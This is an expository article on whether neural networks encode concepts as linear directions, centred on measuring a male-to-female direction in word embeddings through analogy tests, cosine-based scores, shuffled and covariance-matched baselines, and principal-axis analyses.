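# Linear relations between concept vectors in neural networks, and the male-to-female direction

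## What is a concept direction, and what would a male-to-female one be?

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers called vectors, and computes with those. A vector of two numbers describes a point on a plane, or equally the arrow from the origin to that point. A vector of several thousand numbers does the same in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many researchers hold that a concept corresponds to a direction in such a space, so that moving an input's vector along the direction makes the input more French, say, and changes little else. They call this a concept direction.

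Gender is the standard test case because English has many word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "uncle" and "aunt", whose members differ in gender and little else. If a network has a male-to-female direction, the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" should be parallel to the step from "king" to "queen" and to the steps for the other pairs. "Male" and "female" are only experimenters' labels for the two columns of a word list, so the results are about networks and the text they were trained on, not gender itself.

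### How a network turns a word or an image into a vector

The crudest way to represent a word as a vector is to count the words that appear near it. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count how often each word in the vocabulary appears within four words of a given word. Across Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" appears near it twice, while "pie" appears near "information" 5 times and "computer" 3,325 times. The counts for each word form a vector, which captures some of the word's meaning because words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists call this regularity the distributional hypothesis.

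Word embeddings are shorter vectors that come from training instead of counting. The best-known method is word2vec, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced in two versions. One version, skip-gram, uses the vector of each word in a text to predict its neighbours, up to ten places away on either side. After each prediction, training adjusts the vector slightly to improve the prediction. Each word ends up with one fixed vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, so "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

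A modern language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), but then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The LessWrong post *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it, including information from other tokens. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. It depends on context, so "bank" has a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings". Specifying "the vector for queen" inside a language model therefore requires naming the sentence and the layer.

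At the top of the stack the model has to choose a next token. For this it stores another vector for every token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector, and compares each of them with the last hidden state. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the rule as

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right),$$

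where λ(x) is the last hidden state for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the candidate token y. The better the two match, the likelier the token. Unembedding vectors resemble word embeddings in being fixed, one per token, but they serve the output side of the model.

Image networks begin with pixel values and compute vectors layer by layer in much the same way. Researchers often take the vector from the second-to-last layer, just before the network assigns a label. Images have no vocabulary list, so a vector for "man" has to come from photographs of men. Latent space is the general name for the space that contains all these internal vectors.

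### Differences and the angle between them

To get the step from one word to another, subtract the first vector from the second, entry by entry. The result is a difference vector, or offset. Comparing two offsets takes the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides, notes the drawback that long vectors get large dot products merely for being long. Dividing by both lengths removes the effect and leaves the cosine similarity:

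$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad \lVert a\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

An invented language has four words, each represented by two numbers: man (1, 0), woman (1, 1), king (3, 0) and queen (3, 1). Woman − man and queen − king both equal (0, 1), so the cosine between these differences is 1 and the four points form a parallelogram. Equivalently, king − man + woman equals (3, 1), which is queen. Checking that woman − man ≈ queen − king is called the parallelogram test. The other two sides also match, since king − man and queen − woman both equal (2, 0). This is a commoner-to-royal direction, at right angles to the male-to-female direction (0, 1).

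Vectors from a trained network never line up this exactly. If queen were at (3.2, 0.9) instead, its difference from king would be (0.2, 0.9), with a length of about 0.92. The dot product with (0, 1) would be 0.9, so the cosine would fall to about 0.98. That corresponds to an angle of about 12.5 degrees, which is small enough that most people would still call the vectors parallel.

Two pairs can have parallel differences without forming a parallelogram, which also requires the differences to be equal in length. If queen is at (3, 2), the cosine is again 1, but king − man + woman is (3, 1), one unit short of queen, because the difference between king and queen is twice as long as the difference between man and woman. Park and colleagues' definition allows for this, since it only requires each pair's difference to be a positive multiple of a common vector.

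The question of whether vectors for different concepts stand in regular linear relations is often confused with the question of whether a single direction serves for every male–female pair. Suppose the step from king to queen is the same as the step from duke to duchess, and the step from brother to sister is the same as the step from uncle to aunt, but these two shared steps are at a wide angle to each other. The network would then have many linear regularities but no single male-to-female direction. A perfect male-to-female direction would not guarantee regularity among other concepts either. McGregor, Purver and Wiggins (2016) found in *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* that word2vec could handle girl, boy, prince and princess, but completed "elephant is to mouse as big is to" with "huge".

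### Three senses of "linear"

Even for a single concept the word "linear" covers more than one claim. Park and colleagues distinguish three:

- Difference vectors for the concept share a direction, as in the parallelogram example.
- A linear probe can read the concept off. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies a hidden state by a list of learned weights, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability, for instance that the text is about a woman.
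- Adding a suitable vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output, from "king" to "queen", and leaves other things alone, such as the language of the text. Researchers call this steering.

None of these obviously implies another, as small examples show. If man is at (1, 0), woman at (1, 1), king at (1, 2) and queen at (1, 3), then woman minus man and queen minus king are both (0, 1). But the four points lie on one line in the order male, female, male, female, so no linear probe can separate the male words from the female ones. If king is instead at (3, 0) and queen at (5, 1), a probe that uses only the second coordinate classifies all four words correctly, but the two differences, (0, 1) and (2, 1), have a cosine of only 0.45.

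Steering also depends on what the rest of the network does with the information. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate the formation of a representation from its use, because a probe can recover a property that the later layers don't use. A probe can also rely on correlates of the property it is meant to detect. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for gender could end up partly detecting French.

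Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though they are lists of the same length, because they respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose that adding (1, 1) to a hidden state steers a model towards female words, and that a probe with weights (1, 1) detects gender. If we double the first number in every hidden state and make the next layer halve it again, the model still computes the same function. However, the steering vector must now be (2, 1) to have the same effect, and the probe's weights must be (0.5, 1) to give the same score, so the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8.

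The two can also differ without any change of coordinates. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example with the features "cat" and "happy", whose vectors in the network are not perpendicular. The probe for "cat" works perfectly if it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy", but it then points in a different direction from the vector for "cat". Park and colleagues proved theorems that connect the three senses, but only for the last step of a language model, where the model takes inner products of hidden states and unembedding vectors.

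### From a model of analogy to a hypothesis about networks

The parallelogram model of analogy predates the networks. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people hold concepts as points in a space and solve "A is to B as C is to what?" by taking the step from A to B and starting it at C. They predicted that people would choose an answer more often the closer it was to the point where that step ends. In one illustration, they placed eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with son at (0, 0, 0) and aunt at (1, 1, 1), and showed that the change in gender from son to daughter is the same step that leads from uncle to aunt. They had assigned these coordinates by hand, so the example didn't test the model. To test it, they used a space of 30 mammals that another psychologist, Nancy Henley, had derived from people's ratings of how different the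 animals were. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 analogies, and 71% of their first choices were the answer nearest the predicted point.

The parallelogram model has since had a mixed record as an account of how people produce analogies. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, recount that in 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths could predict people's completions better from plain word similarity than from the parallelogram. In the 2026 experiment, raters preferred the completions of most of the language models tested to people's, and those models' completions fitted the parallelogram more closely. The researchers measured the fit in GloVe, a separate set of word embeddings, so this result concerns the models' output words and not their hidden states.

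Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) brought this idea to neural networks in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They trained a small language model on 320 million words of broadcast news and examined its input word vectors. The model was trained only to predict words, but pairs in the same relation had roughly the same offset, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". That sum became the most famous result in the field, though the paper used it only as an illustration, next to a drawing of three male–female pairs. The paper's own test had 8,000 analogy questions about grammar (good–better, year–years, see–saw), and accuracy with the best vectors was almost 40%. The word2vec paper of the same year included a man–woman category in its test, with items such as brother–sister and grandson–granddaughter. Analogy accuracy became the usual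 way to evaluate word vectors, though critics later found flaws in it.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on later still. Lee and colleagues trace its popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions. They counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept present. If that were right, queen minus king would be parallel to woman minus man. King would be royal + adult + male and queen would be royal + adult + female, so subtracting king from queen would leave female − male, which is also what remains of woman minus man. The cancellation is exact only if the two words in each pair share all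 their other concepts, and "queen" differs from "king" in that it can also mean a bee or a rock band.

Authors differ on how much the hypothesis claims. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is very probably false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is safe but hard to refute, since anyone can say that a counterexample was not one of the "some".

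### What a reliable direction would be good for

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, want a unit of analysis. Elhage and colleagues note that it would be convenient if each neuron in an image classifier responded to one recognisable thing, such as the colour red. Most neurons do not, and directions are the leading alternative. If concepts are directions, one dot product measures how strongly a concept is present in a hidden state, and one addition changes that strength. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known case in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified it, which made the model write about the bridge. The course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* explain that the larger ambition is to list all of a model's features, so that researchers could be confident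 that it will never deliberately deceive anybody.

All this assumes that the direction stays the same from one use to the next, but it often differs slightly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift between layers and between languages. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone claiming linearity to specify the model, the location within it, the feature and the data. The feature needs careful definition when it involves gender. Park and colleagues studied the change from nouns like "king" to nouns like "queen", while the Anthropic team studied gender bias in sentences such as one that begins "I asked the nurse a question". A direction for one of these features may not be a direction for the other.

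## How is the alignment of two differences measured?

The simplest measure of how well two differences align is the cosine between them. Most of the early evidence for a male-to-female direction came from a less direct test, in which researchers computed king − man + woman and counted a success if the nearest word was "queen". This test can succeed when the differences are far from parallel, and fail when they are fairly well aligned.

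### The standard analogy test

Take the question "a is to a\* as b is to what?" and call the intended answer b\*. In the usual example a is man, a\* is woman, b is king and b\* is queen. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, gives the standard rule for choosing the answer:

$$x^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x \notin \{a,\,a^*,\,b\}} \cos(x,\; a^* - a + b).$$

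The 3CosAdd method completes the analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?" with the word, other than those three, whose vector has the highest cosine with king − man + woman. For word vectors of length one, this is the word x with the highest value of cos(x, king) + cos(x, woman) − cos(x, man), which gives the method its name. The method therefore favors words similar to "king" and "woman" and dissimilar to "man", and it can choose "queen" even if queen − king isn't parallel to woman − man.

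The method is still in use. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* applies the same arithmetic to whole sentences, such as "the doctor will see the patient", and counts a question as solved if the target sentence ranks among the top k candidates.

Linzen examined how much the test's success depends on the difference vector by using baselines that omit or reverse it. One baseline returns the word nearest to b. Another returns the word nearest to a\* + b, so it uses "woman" but not "man". A third subtracts the step from man to woman instead of adding it. The questions came from the word2vec paper's test set, which has 14 categories and includes 506 questions about gender. The vectors were skip-gram embeddings trained on Wikipedia and a web corpus.

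With embeddings trained on a context window of five words, 3CosAdd scored 60%, the a\* + b baseline 31% and the nearest-word baseline 24%. For plurals, the nearest word to the singular was the right answer 70% of the time, and even a step in the wrong direction gave the right answer 45% of the time. With a window of two words, 3CosAdd scored 53%, but the a\* + b and nearest-word baselines scored only 12% and 11%, so these embeddings were better evidence for consistent differences despite the lower 3CosAdd score.

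Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. The direction of the question shouldn't matter, because if woman − man is parallel to queen − king, then man − woman is parallel to king − queen. The largest drop was for US cities and their states, from 69% to 17%. The reversed question is partly ambiguous there, since a state has many cities. But accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though a country normally has one capital.

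The most damaging result came from allowing input words as answers. The nearest word was then b, the third input word, in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%, so the usual answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" would be "king".

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same pattern on a harder test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups:

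- inflections, such as student–students
- derivations, such as home–homeless
- encyclopedic relations, such as Athens–Greece and also male–female pairs like actor–actress
- lexicographic relations, such as synonyms and opposites.

With the ban in place, 3CosAdd got 59% of the inflections right in GloVe vectors, 26% of the encyclopedic questions and 8% of the derivations. Accuracy fell steadily as b and b\* got further apart. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" with ten model pairs, and only apply–reapply worked. Tell–retell gave "betrothed" and appear–reappear gave "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the ten differences must have pointed in different directions.

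### The "doctor" example

The ban on input words matters most when the natural answer is one of them. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the ban rules out "white". A better-known example is "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", which many people have cited as proof that word embeddings contain gender stereotypes.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the usual software could not have returned "doctor" because it excludes the input words from the possible answers. They removed this restriction and reran the question on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Both the "he" and "she" version and the "man" and "woman" version then returned "doctor". With the restriction, they returned "nurse" and "gynecologist" respectively. In the other famous example, the same change turned the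 answer from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

This doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the ban, the answer is nearly always b, whatever the question, so the answer "doctor" is about as uninformative as "nurse". Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy on the word2vec paper's questions fell from 74% to 21% when they lifted the ban, mostly because the program returned an input word such as "king". They accept that embeddings encode human biases, which other methods have detected, and conclude only that analogies are a bad way to look for them.

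They also found that the choice of which answers to report can decide the result. In the first version of a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally posed their questions the wrong way round. They still found examples that seemed to support their hypothesis, because they chose from lists of top answers instead of taking the first answer each time.

### Why the input word wins

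*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) rejects the explanation that the difference between "man" and "woman" is so short that adding it to "king" hardly moves the point. Rogers and colleagues suggested this explanation for plurals, where subtracting the singular from the plural might leave almost nothing. But the differences for different pairs are about equally long, so the one from "man" to "woman" should be long enough to get from "king" to "queen".

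In the supplement to *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, Dufter and Schütze report a mean cosine of 0.69 between regular singulars and their plurals in the Google News vectors. Two vectors of length one with cosine s differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2s), so at a cosine of 0.69 the difference is about 0.79 long, not much shorter than the word vectors.

The real problem is the direction of the step. Write u for woman − man and v for queen − king, and suppose all word vectors have length one. The point b + u has a higher cosine with the answer b\* than with the input word b if

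$$(b+u)\cdot b^* > (b+u)\cdot b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad u\cdot v > -\,b\cdot v .$$

Since b and b\* have length one, b · v equals s − 1, where s is now the cosine between b and b\*. The squared length of v is 2 − 2s, so the right-hand side, 1 − s, is half of it. Dividing both sides by the lengths of u and v gives

$$\cos(u,v) > \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{2\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

If the two pairs are equally similar, u and v are equally long and the threshold is exactly 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

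If a step from "king" is as long as the distance to "queen" but points 60 degrees away from the direction of "queen", the end point forms an equilateral triangle with the two words and is equally far from both. At a larger angle, the end point is closer to "king". For the analogy to return "queen", the end point must be closer to "queen" than to every other word in the vocabulary, not only "king".

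Few differences in real embeddings are that well aligned. For inflections in the word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.295 between differences, or an angle of about 73 degrees. A typical step therefore ends about 19% further from the answer than from the input word. Accuracy on these relations was 69% when input words were excluded as answers and 10% when they were allowed. For GloVe, which had a mean cosine of 0.345, the accuracies were 65% and 22%.

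The threshold also depends on the model pair. If man and woman were twice as far apart as king and queen, a cosine above 0.25 would be enough. Two researchers who illustrate the same relation with different pairs may therefore get different answers from the same embedding.

With the ban in place the test has the opposite fault, and can be passed with very little alignment. Fournier and colleagues split the answer's score into parts:

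$$(b+u)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + u\cdot v + u\cdot b.$$

The quantity of interest is u · v, which measures the alignment of the differences. The last part, u · b, does not involve the answer. In the word2vec vectors, the largest part was b · b\*, the similarity between king and queen. That explains why Linzen's nearest-word baseline did so well on plurals. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, conclude that a theory of why 3CosAdd succeeds might explain the quirks of the test instead of the alignment of the differences.

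### Comparing the differences directly

One way to repair the search is to look for the word x that makes x − b most parallel to u, instead of the word nearest to b + u. Fournier and colleagues recount that Levy and Goldberg tried this in 2014 and that it failed on questions that 3CosAdd solved. In a large vocabulary, some unrelated words lie in roughly the right direction from b.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues limited the distance between x and b to at most 1. Nissim and colleagues found that the answer for "doctor" then depends on the limit and the vocabulary size. With a limit of 1, the program returned "nurse" for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "midwife" for 50,000 and "gynecologist" for 100,000. With a limit of 0.8, it returned "doctors" for the two smaller vocabularies.

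Fournier and colleagues dropped the search altogether and proposed two scores that need no vocabulary. The offset concentration score is the mean cosine between the differences of all the pairs in a relation:

$$\mathrm{OCS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

For a BATS relation with 50 word pairs, the score averages 1,225 distinct comparisons. A score of 1 means all the differences are parallel, and unrelated differences score about 0.

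A positive score can also come from words that merely form two clusters. In an embedding, all male words might be scattered around one point and all female words around another, with each word as far from its cluster's centre as the two centres are from each other, in a direction unrelated to any other word's. King is then no closer to queen than to any other female word. The cosine between queen − king and woman − man is still about 0.33, because both differences include the step from the male centre to the female centre.

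To detect this, Fournier and colleagues shuffle the pairs by keeping the start words in place and reassigning the end words, so that "king" might go with "aunt", and "uncle" with "woman". In the embedding just described, the mean cosine stays at 0.33 after shuffling. Now suppose that the two words in each pair, such as "king" and "queen", are displaced from their respective centres in the same direction and by the same amount. The true differences then have a cosine of 1, while the shuffled ones still average about 0.33. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between true and shuffled pairs, because shuffled pairs can score above zero even when the true pairs share a direction.

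The pairing consistency score measures this gap. For each relation, Fournier and colleagues make 50 shuffled sets of pairs, compute the cosines between the differences in each set, and compare them with the cosines for the true pairs. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than a randomly chosen one from the shuffled pairs. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the two groups of cosines are perfectly separated.

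These are the results for the word2vec vectors, averaged over the relations in each group:

| BATS group | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic relations | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflections, true pairs are clearly more parallel than shuffled ones, but for encyclopedic relations, shuffling barely reduces the concentration. Fournier and colleagues got a score of 0.204 by pairing the real end words with random start words, which is higher than the score for the true pairs. They attribute this to the end words clustering together.

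Repeated words probably contribute too. If two pairs share an end word and their words are otherwise unrelated, the shared word alone gives their differences a cosine of 0.5. When the vectors for the end word x and the start words y and z are perpendicular and have length one, (x − y) · (x − z) is 1 and each difference has length √2. Several encyclopedic relations, such as the one between things and their colours, use the same end words in many pairs.

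The two scores can also rank embeddings differently from the standard test. Numberbatch, an embedding built partly from a database of general knowledge, scored 36% on inflections in the standard test, against 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was higher than word2vec's, at 0.924.

Which score matters depends on the claim. A concentration that persists after shuffling is compatible with the claim that male words lie on one side of the space and female words on the other. The claim that one step leads from king to queen, not just to some female word, also requires pairing consistency.

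Fournier and colleagues published averages for the four groups but no separate score for male–female pairs. The encyclopedic average is a poor substitute because male–female pairs seem to be unlike the rest of that group. In Dufter and Schütze's results for the Google News vectors, the two words in a male–female pair have a mean cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.35 for the whole encyclopedic group. Analogy methods other than 3CosAdd found the right word for 66% to 68% of the male–female pairs and 32% to 35% of the whole group. These figures don't measure whether the differences are parallel.

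Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, used the same test set and found mean cosines between differences of only 0.05 to 0.11 across 19 sets of word embeddings. They called the differences closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The four word2vec figures in the table above average 0.17. The gap may be partly explained by how the teams handled words with several right answers, since Fournier and colleagues kept only the first answer while Kennedy and colleagues kept them all.

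The differences are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, as Fournier and Dunbar agree, but the two correctly add that the differences are more parallel than those of unmatched pairs.

### What chance looks like

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. To see how close to perpendicular, take one of them as the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector, if that vector has length one. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

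$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

which is about 0.06 for the 300 dimensions of a common word embedding and 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of a mid-sized language model's hidden states. Fournier and colleagues confirmed that the average is zero by pairing random start words with random end words, which gave a concentration of 0.000.

By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 in 300 dimensions is five times the typical size, and a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is more than six times. But the formula applies only if all directions are equally likely, which isn't true in trained networks. Their vectors spread out much further along some directions than others, so two unrelated differences are more likely to have a large cosine, positive or negative.

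A standard measure of this unevenness is the participation ratio. If the variances along the principal axes of the space are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

$$P = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio P equals the number of dimensions d if all the variances are equal, and approaches 1 if one axis has nearly all the variance. The typical cosine between unrelated differences is roughly 1/√P instead of 1/√d. In a space with 300 dimensions and a participation ratio of 50, that is about 0.14, more than twice the 0.06 that 1/√d gives.

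Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, therefore recommends comparing any measurement with a null, which is artificial data that has the same mean and covariance as the embedding but is otherwise random. By Quigley's convention, a result counts as structure only if it lies at least about three standard deviations from the null's average, in the predicted direction. A result that stands out only against completely uniform random vectors is weak evidence.

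The statistics in the paper describe the overall shape of an embedding, not differences between word pairs, but they show how much the choice of null matters. One estimator put the local dimension of GloVe and word2vec at 26 to 27, in a space of 300 dimensions. Random data with the same covariance fills all 300 dimensions, but the same estimator put its dimension at only 61 to 71. The embeddings still scored lower than the random data, but the gap was much smaller than the gap between their scores and 300. A measure that other researchers had used as a sign of tree-like structure was within two standard deviations of its null.

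Quigley retrained the embeddings on shuffled text, which keeps each word's frequency but removes its context, because matching the covariance doesn't show where a pattern comes from. The retrained embeddings kept at most 13% of the shortfall in dimension, so the shortfall depends mostly on which words occur together. But when Quigley measured how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap, skip-gram vectors trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the original excess over the null.

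Random vectors and shuffled pairs can't replace each other as baselines, because random vectors show how much alignment to expect from the shape of the space, while shuffled pairs show how much to expect from the two groups of words. Shuffling can also give very different baselines in different settings. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares the neighbourhoods of matching sentences inside the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the similarity falls to about zero when the sentences are mismatched. Shuffling a list of male–female pairs is a milder change, because every shuffled pair still runs from a male word to a female one.

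### Averages and principal axes

Researchers who want a single male-to-female direction often scale each difference to length one, average them, and then check how closely each difference aligns with the average. This overstates the agreement, because each difference is part of the average. If N of these differences are all perpendicular, their sum has length √N, and each has a dot product of 1 with the sum, all of it from its own term. Each therefore has a cosine of 1/√N with the average. That is 0.30 for 11 pairs and 0.14 for the 50 pairs of a BATS relation, even though the differences have a cosine of 0 with one another.

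Fournier and colleagues give the general formula for the mean cosine between the differences and their average:

$$\mathrm{MSM} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{OCS}}.$$

Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, report a value of 0.433 on this measure for skip-gram vectors on BATS, with a pairing consistency of 0.675. With 50 pairs per relation, 0.433 corresponds to a mean cosine of only about 0.17 between one difference and another, well below the threshold of 0.5.

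Testing each pair against the average of the other pairs avoids counting the pair towards its own score. Perpendicular differences then score zero, as they should. With 11 pairs and a cosine of 0.25 between every two differences, the mean cosine with the average is 0.56 if the average includes the tested pair and 0.44 if it doesn't.

Even the held-out figure is well above 0.25, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each pair and so estimates the shared direction better than any single difference does. A cosine between two pairs is therefore not comparable to a cosine between a pair and an average. Pairs that share a word, or that are forms of the same words, such as man–woman and men–women, should be held out together. Otherwise the average still contains some of what is peculiar to the pair being tested.

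Kennedy and colleagues learned each relation from all its pairs but one, then predicted the missing word in the pair left out, allowing input words as answers. They scored each method from 0 to 1, based on whether it found the right words and how highly it ranked them. For the Google News vectors, adding the average difference scored 0.35, while the best method scored 0.58. That method combined a direction perpendicular to a boundary between start words and end words with a classifier for the end words. So the vectors contained the information despite the low cosines, but the average difference was a poor way to extract it.

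Another common summary is the share of the differences that lies along their first principal axis. This axis is the line through the origin that captures as much as possible of the sum of the squared lengths. For N differences of equal length, with the same non-negative cosine c between every two, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,c}{N}.$$

Ten differences with pairwise cosines of 0.5 therefore have 55% of their sum of squares on one axis. If all ten were perpendicular, the share would be 10%, because no axis could capture more than the equivalent of one difference. For ten differences, a share of 28% corresponds to a pairwise cosine of 0.2, which may be well above chance. In this evenly spaced case, the share is the square of the differences' mean cosine with their average (0.55 is about 0.74²), so reporting both adds no evidence.

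Software for principal component analysis usually subtracts the mean first, which is a mistake here because the mean of the differences is the direction in question. Subtracting it would remove the shared direction and leave the ten differences with pairwise cosines of 0.5 spread evenly over nine axes, with 11% on each.

### Controls for a sound test

- Report cosines between the differences themselves. If there is also an analogy search, allow the input words as answers and give the score of the nearest-word baseline.
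- Compare the true pairs with shuffled pairs made from the same two word lists.
- Set the level of chance with random data that matches the covariance of the vectors, as well as with the 1/√d formula.
- Test an average direction only on held-out pairs, and hold out pairs with shared or related words together.
- State the number of pairs next to any figure for an average or a principal axis, and do not subtract the mean difference.
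- Fix the word list in advance and report every pair on it.
- Specify the inner product, because a different choice changes the cosines.

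## Do word embeddings contain a male-to-female direction?

In English word embeddings, the steps from common male words to their female counterparts point in similar directions, though they are far from parallel. In the most studied embedding, two such steps are typically about 60 degrees apart, while steps between random words are about 90 degrees apart. The steps are similar enough that their average gives a male-to-female direction that sorts many gendered words correctly, but a direction based on a single pair, such as "he" and "she", gives different results from one based on another pair. The average direction also mixes words that are female by definition, such as "queen", with words that merely have female associations, such as "nurse".

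### What the king–queen result measured

Mikolov and colleagues supported their 2013 claim about gender with the king–queen sum and a drawing of three word pairs. They also tested their vectors on grammar and on 69 semantic relations. The semantic test meant judging how well a word pair fits a relation, for example whether "clothing" is to "shirt" as "dish" is to "bowl". Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. Neither test scored gender separately or measured the angle between one male–female difference and another.

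Getting "queen" from the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) took 550 word pairs unrelated to gender and asked questions such as "man is to apple as woman is to what?". With the input words excluded as usual, the answer was "apples". Adding the "woman" minus "man" vector to the first word of a pair returned the second word in 22% of all cases and in 76% of the plurals. These results, like Linzen's baselines, suggest that the search often just returns a near neighbour of the starting word, here "apple".

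### Ten pairs and their first principal axis

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a direction shared by many pairs of female and male words. They didn't want to rely on a single pair because a word can have several uses. "Man", for instance, is also an exclamation, a verb and a word for people in general. They used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word, and scaled each vector to length one. Their ten pairs were she–he, her–his, herself–himself, woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy, female–male, mother–father, daughter–son and Mary–John.

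Bolukbasi and colleagues write that the differences between paired female and male words "are not parallel in practice". Every pair would have the same difference if "grandmother" were "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" were "wise" plus "guy", but they call this a caricature. One reason the differences vary is that each pair has associations of its own. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is larger than for other pairs. Some words also have a second meaning, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and the word counts from any finite text are noisy.

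They then looked for the line that best fits all ten differences:

1. Subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and scale the difference to length one.
2. Compute the principal axes of the ten differences and the share of the variance on each axis.
3. Do the same for ten random vectors, and average the shares over 1,000 draws.

The first axis accounted for most of the variance, far more than any other. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed the shares only in a bar chart, but Zhang and colleagues later measured a mean cosine of 0.5 between the same ten differences, which implies a share of about 55% or more. For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, the first axis would account for about 13%, and the shares of the later axes would decline gradually. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the first axis as their gender direction. Their procedure centres each pair on its midpoint and doesn't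 subtract the average difference, so it keeps the direction that the pairs share.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, compared the original gender pairs with shuffled pairs, a harder baseline to beat than random vectors. They trained word2vec on 8,888 New York Times articles from the spring of 2016 and repeated the training on 20 resamples of the text. With the original pairs, one axis dominated, as in the Google News vectors. With shuffled pairs, no single axis dominated, though the shares of variance still fell off faster than for random words. A shuffled pair such as "she" and "father" differs in word type (pronoun and family word) as well as gender, and in a list this varied, the other differences outweigh gender.

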